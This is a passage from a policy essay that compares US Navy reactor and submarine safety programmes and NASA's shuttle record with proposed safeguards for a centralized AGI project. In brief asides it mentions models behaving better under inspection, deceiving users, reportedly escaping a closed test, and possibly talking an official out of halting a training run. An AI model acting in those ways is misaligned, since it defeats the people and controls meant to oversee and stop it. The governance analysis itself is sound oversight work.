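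Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best policies scored close to zero on how companies investigate complaints. Meta's policy looked reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement that forbade criticism. Policies and public disputes don't show outsiders how often a worried researcher's message reaches a chief executive, or how many people write an email like Rocha's and do not send it.

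Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The change resembles NASA's shifting view of foam, where the limit also moved as the programme approached it. But OpenAI paused twice within four months of the index's cut-off date, so a weaker promise did not rule out a pause.

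Almost no company had an independent review of its own safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI also said that some outside testing finished only after its staff were already using a model widely, which is too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

The grades should be read with some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish, which it cannot verify. Companies in China, where the state has more influence over AI, got a D- or an F, and the reviewers described leaving safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so their low grades may partly reflect how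 little they publish. The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture.

An outside panel can judge safety better if it has access to an organisation's staff and work. In 1999, after a wiring fault on a shuttle flight, NASA let a team under Harry McDonald examine the programme and interview the people who maintained the spacecraft. In March 2000, the team warned, correctly, that managers were accepting risks because earlier flights had succeeded. The warning came nearly three years before *Columbia*'s last launch, but the team had no power to stop a flight.

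## State programmes with strong safety records, and what an AI project could copy

Two US Navy programmes, one for nuclear reactors and one for keeping submarines watertight, give engineers the power to stop work, which the McDonald team lacked. Both are run by the state and do much of their work in secret, and both have much better safety records than the space shuttle. They are the best evidence that state control need not weaken safety.

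### Naval Reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is responsible for every reactor on an American warship, from its design to its disposal. Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, set it up in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. He held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so neither could easily overrule him. The navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would have ended his career, but senators who admired him made it reverse its decision.

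The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's headquarters controls the work tightly, according to the program's own guide (2025). Headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions, and its representatives work inside the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. New operators study theory for 24 weeks and spend another 24 qualifying on a working reactor, then join a ship and qualify again. Officers must take a course at headquarters before they can command a nuclear ship. Houston (2026) says in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates in person, as Rickover did.

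On 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order that preserved his system, and in 1984 Congress made it law. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gives the director an eight-year term, twice as long as a president's. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Only the energy and navy secretaries, acting together, can end the term early.

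By December 2024 the navy's programme had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a reactor accident. The world's civilian power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents have destroyed the cores of five of them, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate the navy would have had about two accidents on average, with a 15% chance of none, so its record is only limited evidence that its reactors are safer than civilian ones.

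Other military reactors are a better comparison, and several had fatal accidents. In January 1961 a US Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. That July a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system, began to overheat. The crew improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Reactor accidents on two other Soviet submarines killed nine people in 1968 and ten in 1985. Governments owned all these reactors, so Rickover's methods probably explain much of the US Navy's safety record.

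Congress abolished the AEC partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Yet Naval Reactors, Rickover's programme, belonged to the AEC and still sets and enforces its own safety standards, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. This may work partly because a director who cuts a corner is likely to still be in office when the reactor fails. The ships also call at more than 150 foreign ports, whose governments could turn them away after an accident.

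But the programme depends so much on its director that a bad one could do a lot of harm. Even Rickover accepted gifts worth about $68,000 from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines, and the navy secretary censured him for it in 1985.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The navy never established the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives its best reconstruction. *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, workers used a new ultrasonic method to test only as many joints as they could without delaying the ship. Of the 145 they tested, 14% were below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all.

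At least one joint on *Thresher* probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes. The sinking does not count as a reactor accident, although the loss of reactor power contributed to it.

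Less than two months later the navy created SUBSAFE, a scheme that certifies that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if something goes wrong. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers identify every part that either ability depends on, then certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Each job must have a signed record, such as a weld form or a pressure test result, and even good work cannot be certified without one.

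Three independent offices share control. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements, and only its specialists can approve an exception, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a rule to save time. A safety office audits the shipyards, the contractors and even headquarters. A submarine cannot begin sea trials until the technical authority and the safety office have approved its records and the official who signs the certificate has dealt with any dissent. A second review follows the trials.

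Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier losses include some very primitive boats. But the navy lost three submarines in the 18 years after the Second World War, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. In 2005 the certified submarine USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the boat surfaced and sailed back to Guam.

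SUBSAFE also experienced normalization of deviance. In 1984, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, the navy ordered a review of the whole programme. Audits and several breakdowns in certified parts showed that workers had begun to treat standards as goals. Sullivan reports that the reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". The safety office became independent only in 1985. NASA had similar problems with the shuttle's O-rings in those years, but the navy looked for complacency before it had lost a crew because of it.

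The scheme also depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel for the navy's submarines, and the navy's checks did not catch it. No submarine sank because of the falsified tests. The metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021.

### Why the *Columbia* board admired them

NASA was already studying what it could learn from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, when the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost. Its *NNBE Interim Report* on the subject came out on 20 December 2002, four weeks before *Columbia*'s last launch.

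The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) presented both navy programmes as models, mainly because they separate the people who control the technical rules from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled the technical rules as well as cost and schedule. The board also thought SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

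The board admired how the navy handled disagreement and past mistakes. Naval Reactors encourages minority opinions, and if nobody objects to a decision, its managers must look for the weaknesses themselves. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. The board found that NASA did not use any of its own accidents to train new engineers this way.

Its third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the air force's rockets before launch. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks cannot explain the whole gap, because the two groups flew different mixes of rockets.

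The board chose its model organizations for their good records, so its comparison does not show how many others had similar rules and failed anyway. The history of SUBSAFE is stronger evidence, because the same navy had a much better safety record after it adopted the rules.

### How much would work for AI

Naval Reactors has worked with a stable technology for most of its history, using pressurized-water reactors in every new class of nuclear-powered warship since the late 1950s. The reactor plant for the new *Columbia*-class submarine took more than twenty years to develop, and its core should last as long as the ship. AI labs release new models every few months, so a model might be replaced before inspectors finished certifying it.

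Engineers also understand reactors much better than AI researchers understand models. They can calculate when fuel will overheat, and Rickover's successors can choose designs that stay stable without immediate action by the crew. Nobody can similarly calculate when a model will deceive its users. A model may also behave better during an inspection, a problem that inspectors of reactor welds don't face.

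However, Naval Reactors did good safety work even as a young programme, while developing new technology in a Cold War race with a rival state. In less than seven years, Rickover's team developed new materials, built a full-size reactor on land and took the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, to sea. The first crew began training two and a half years before the submarine sailed. But the team could test the complete system at a remote site and trust the results.

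SUBSAFE's narrow focus on keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface is probably the part of the navy's approach that would transfer best to AI. No inspector can yet certify that a frontier model is safe in general, but one could certify that the model cannot leave its test network, that operators can shut it down, and that nobody, including the model, can alter its logs. These protections, which are roughly equivalent to SUBSAFE's, depend more on the data centre than on the model, so a certificate might remain valid through several generations of models. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test in July 2026 because the test lacked this kind of protection.

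The navy is also a patient customer, because it has no other source of nuclear submarines and must operate each one for decades. A president who had created an AI project to beat China might rush it, as Marshal Nedelin rushed his rocket. Even the navy is not always patient. A naval reactor takes six to eight years to produce, and in June 2026 a House committee worried that plans to buy a new nuclear-powered battleship quickly would disrupt the suppliers, Exchange Monitor (2026) reported.

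### Seven features for a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to design such safeguards for AI. It proposes ways to reduce the danger if a government centralizes AI development, without arguing for or against doing so. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but the paper does not give the number of interviews or identify who said what, so the proposals are best read as one researcher's synthesis.

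The paper announces four priorities for the project but describes only three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race if the evidence looks bad, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds, including how to use its advantage without provoking a war.

The table sets the seven features beside the historical cases that bear on them most directly.

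| Feature | What it would require | Historical case | Does the case support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency line to the president and a panel to settle dissent | CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence, cut delivery to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one | Yes on speed, but *Challenger*'s engineers spoke up and their managers did not pass it on |
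| Pause protocols | Any employee can halt training, and each new stage needs approval | SUBSAFE withholds a certificate until the evidence is complete | Yes |
| Board oversight | Congress creates a board of experts that can forbid a training run | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees nuclear weapons plants | Partly, because that board can only advise |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a flight far lower than engineers did | Yes |
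| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the project track rivals and plan for crises | The US Air Force exaggerated the missile gap | Yes, though good intelligence may not change the plan |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 | Yes, though a chip's work is harder to detect than an explosion |
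| Automated research plan | Limits on the speed and authority of AI researchers | None is close | Unknown |

Hastings-Woodhouse wants every employee to be able to halt a training run. A designated official would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, in case it could talk them out of halting the run. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board.

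NASA's experience suggests that this right does little by itself. Its officials told the *Columbia* investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the investigators found that the shuttle programme did not work that way. SUBSAFE depends less on its junior staff because work cannot proceed until someone signs. The paper includes a similar rule, which looks more promising. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training begins, after its first phase, before internal use and before a model gains new permissions. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority.

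The paper admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Following its rules would therefore probably mean long pauses, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts. People who support a state project mainly for speed want something quite different.

There is a strong case for having a separate team estimate risk. After the *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An AI risk team would have much less evidence, because experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and have no past ones to check their estimates against. But managers would still find it harder to quietly lower an estimate made by a separate team.

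Better intelligence about rivals might also change less than the paper suggests. The main reason for the Manhattan Project was the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else kept working.

The limits on automated research are the least tested of the seven. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, and proposes a hard cap on the speed-up without saying what the cap should be. Much of the expected benefit of pooling chips comes from running more AI researchers, so a strict cap would remove much of the reason for merging the labs.

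### Rival teams inside one project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each approach to safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The teams could merge later if one approach looked especially promising. The same idea could apply to building the models.

Rickover had two teams work on different naval reactors. In 1949 he hired Westinghouse to work on one cooled by pressurized water, and in 1950 he asked General Electric to adapt one cooled by liquid metal. The first went to sea in *Nautilus* and the second later in USS *Seawolf*, and experience showed that water was better for ships. Although Rickover controlled both teams, he got a fair comparison, partly because each had its own contractor and laboratory. Both laboratories still exist, but one contractor, Fluor, now runs them.

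The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore both stayed open after the Cold War and have remained rivals. Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, each has reviewed the other's work on whether ageing warheads would still function. An AI project could likewise use a second team to look for dangerous behaviour that the first had missed or come to accept.

Having two rival teams would slow development somewhat compared with merging them. On Greenblatt's formula, two teams with half the chips each would work about 1.4 times as fast as one of today's labs, compared with 1.9 times for a single merged team. The rival teams would probably need separate budgets, a guaranteed share of the chips, and the right to report directly to the board. Otherwise the project's director could withhold resources from one team, or merge the two the first time they disagreed.

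### An Apollo for AI, or an alliance

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) oppose a single secret project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research institute RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that secrecy would destroy public trust and concentrate power, and could start a race that the United States might lose, because China is adding electricity generation about five times as fast. They also doubt that anyone could keep the knowledge secret.

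One proposal calls for a public, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo. It would help small businesses and schools adopt AI, and pay for uses of AI in areas such as health care. It would fund research into safety and into alternatives to today's models. It would also build shared data sets and power stations, and present AI to China as a peaceful scientific effort. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, which the proposal puts at $100 billion today.

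This would preserve the number of independent teams and perhaps increase it, since the government would pay for ideas that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell want rigorous testing and partnership with companies, but they do not address the main safety question, which is who could stop a dangerous training run. The largest technology companies already spend several times $100 billion a year on data centres, so public money would give officials little control over them. In the original Apollo programme, NASA had that control because it was the only customer for a Moon rocket.

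Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies is closer to a merger. It would concentrate frontier training at a few heavily guarded sites. Countries would have a reason to join, since only members with approved regulation could import the most advanced chips. Several governments would see the safety evidence, which would make a bad decision harder to hide than in a national project. An urgent pause might take longer, though, if the partners had to agree on it.

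Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, as the international rules for nuclear energy did. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, the partnership would probably come too late to govern the models its supporters worry about most.

### What would stop a government from removing the safeguards

Any of these designs could weaken over time. NASA set up an office for reliability and quality in the early 1960s, and by 1963 it was gone from the agency's organization charts. Congress's auditors warned in 1990 that the safety organization NASA had rebuilt after *Challenger* was still not independent, and NASA had not fixed this by the time it lost *Columbia*.

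Putting a safeguard into law makes it harder to remove. Reagan's order on Naval Reactors remains in force "until changed by law", so a later president cannot cancel it alone, and Congress protected it again when it reorganized the nuclear weapons agencies in 1999. But the president appoints both secretaries who can end the director's term, and can dismiss either for refusing to do so. The navy's reliance on its reactors probably protects the director as much as the law does.

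Hastings-Woodhouse also relies on Congress, which would create the board and give it binding powers. Two of the bodies the paper uses as models show how an executive can weaken such a board without abolishing it. In 2017 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's own chairman proposed closing it, and in 2018 the Department of Energy restricted its access to information and staff. Congress responded by strengthening the board's right of access. The law allows a president to remove members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons.

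A board that had just halted the country's most important AI project would face much more pressure than either. Congress could fund the board several years in advance, require it to publish its votes, and make training illegal without its consent, so that the project would have to stop if the board had no members. Soviet designers had no comparable protection against a ruler who changed his mind. But a Congress frightened of China could repeal all of this in a week.

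Allies could add a check that Congress does not control, but only while Washington needs them. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1946, when the United States could make bombs without British help, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the research, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. An ally in an AI project would have more leverage if it controlled something the project could not quickly replace, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.
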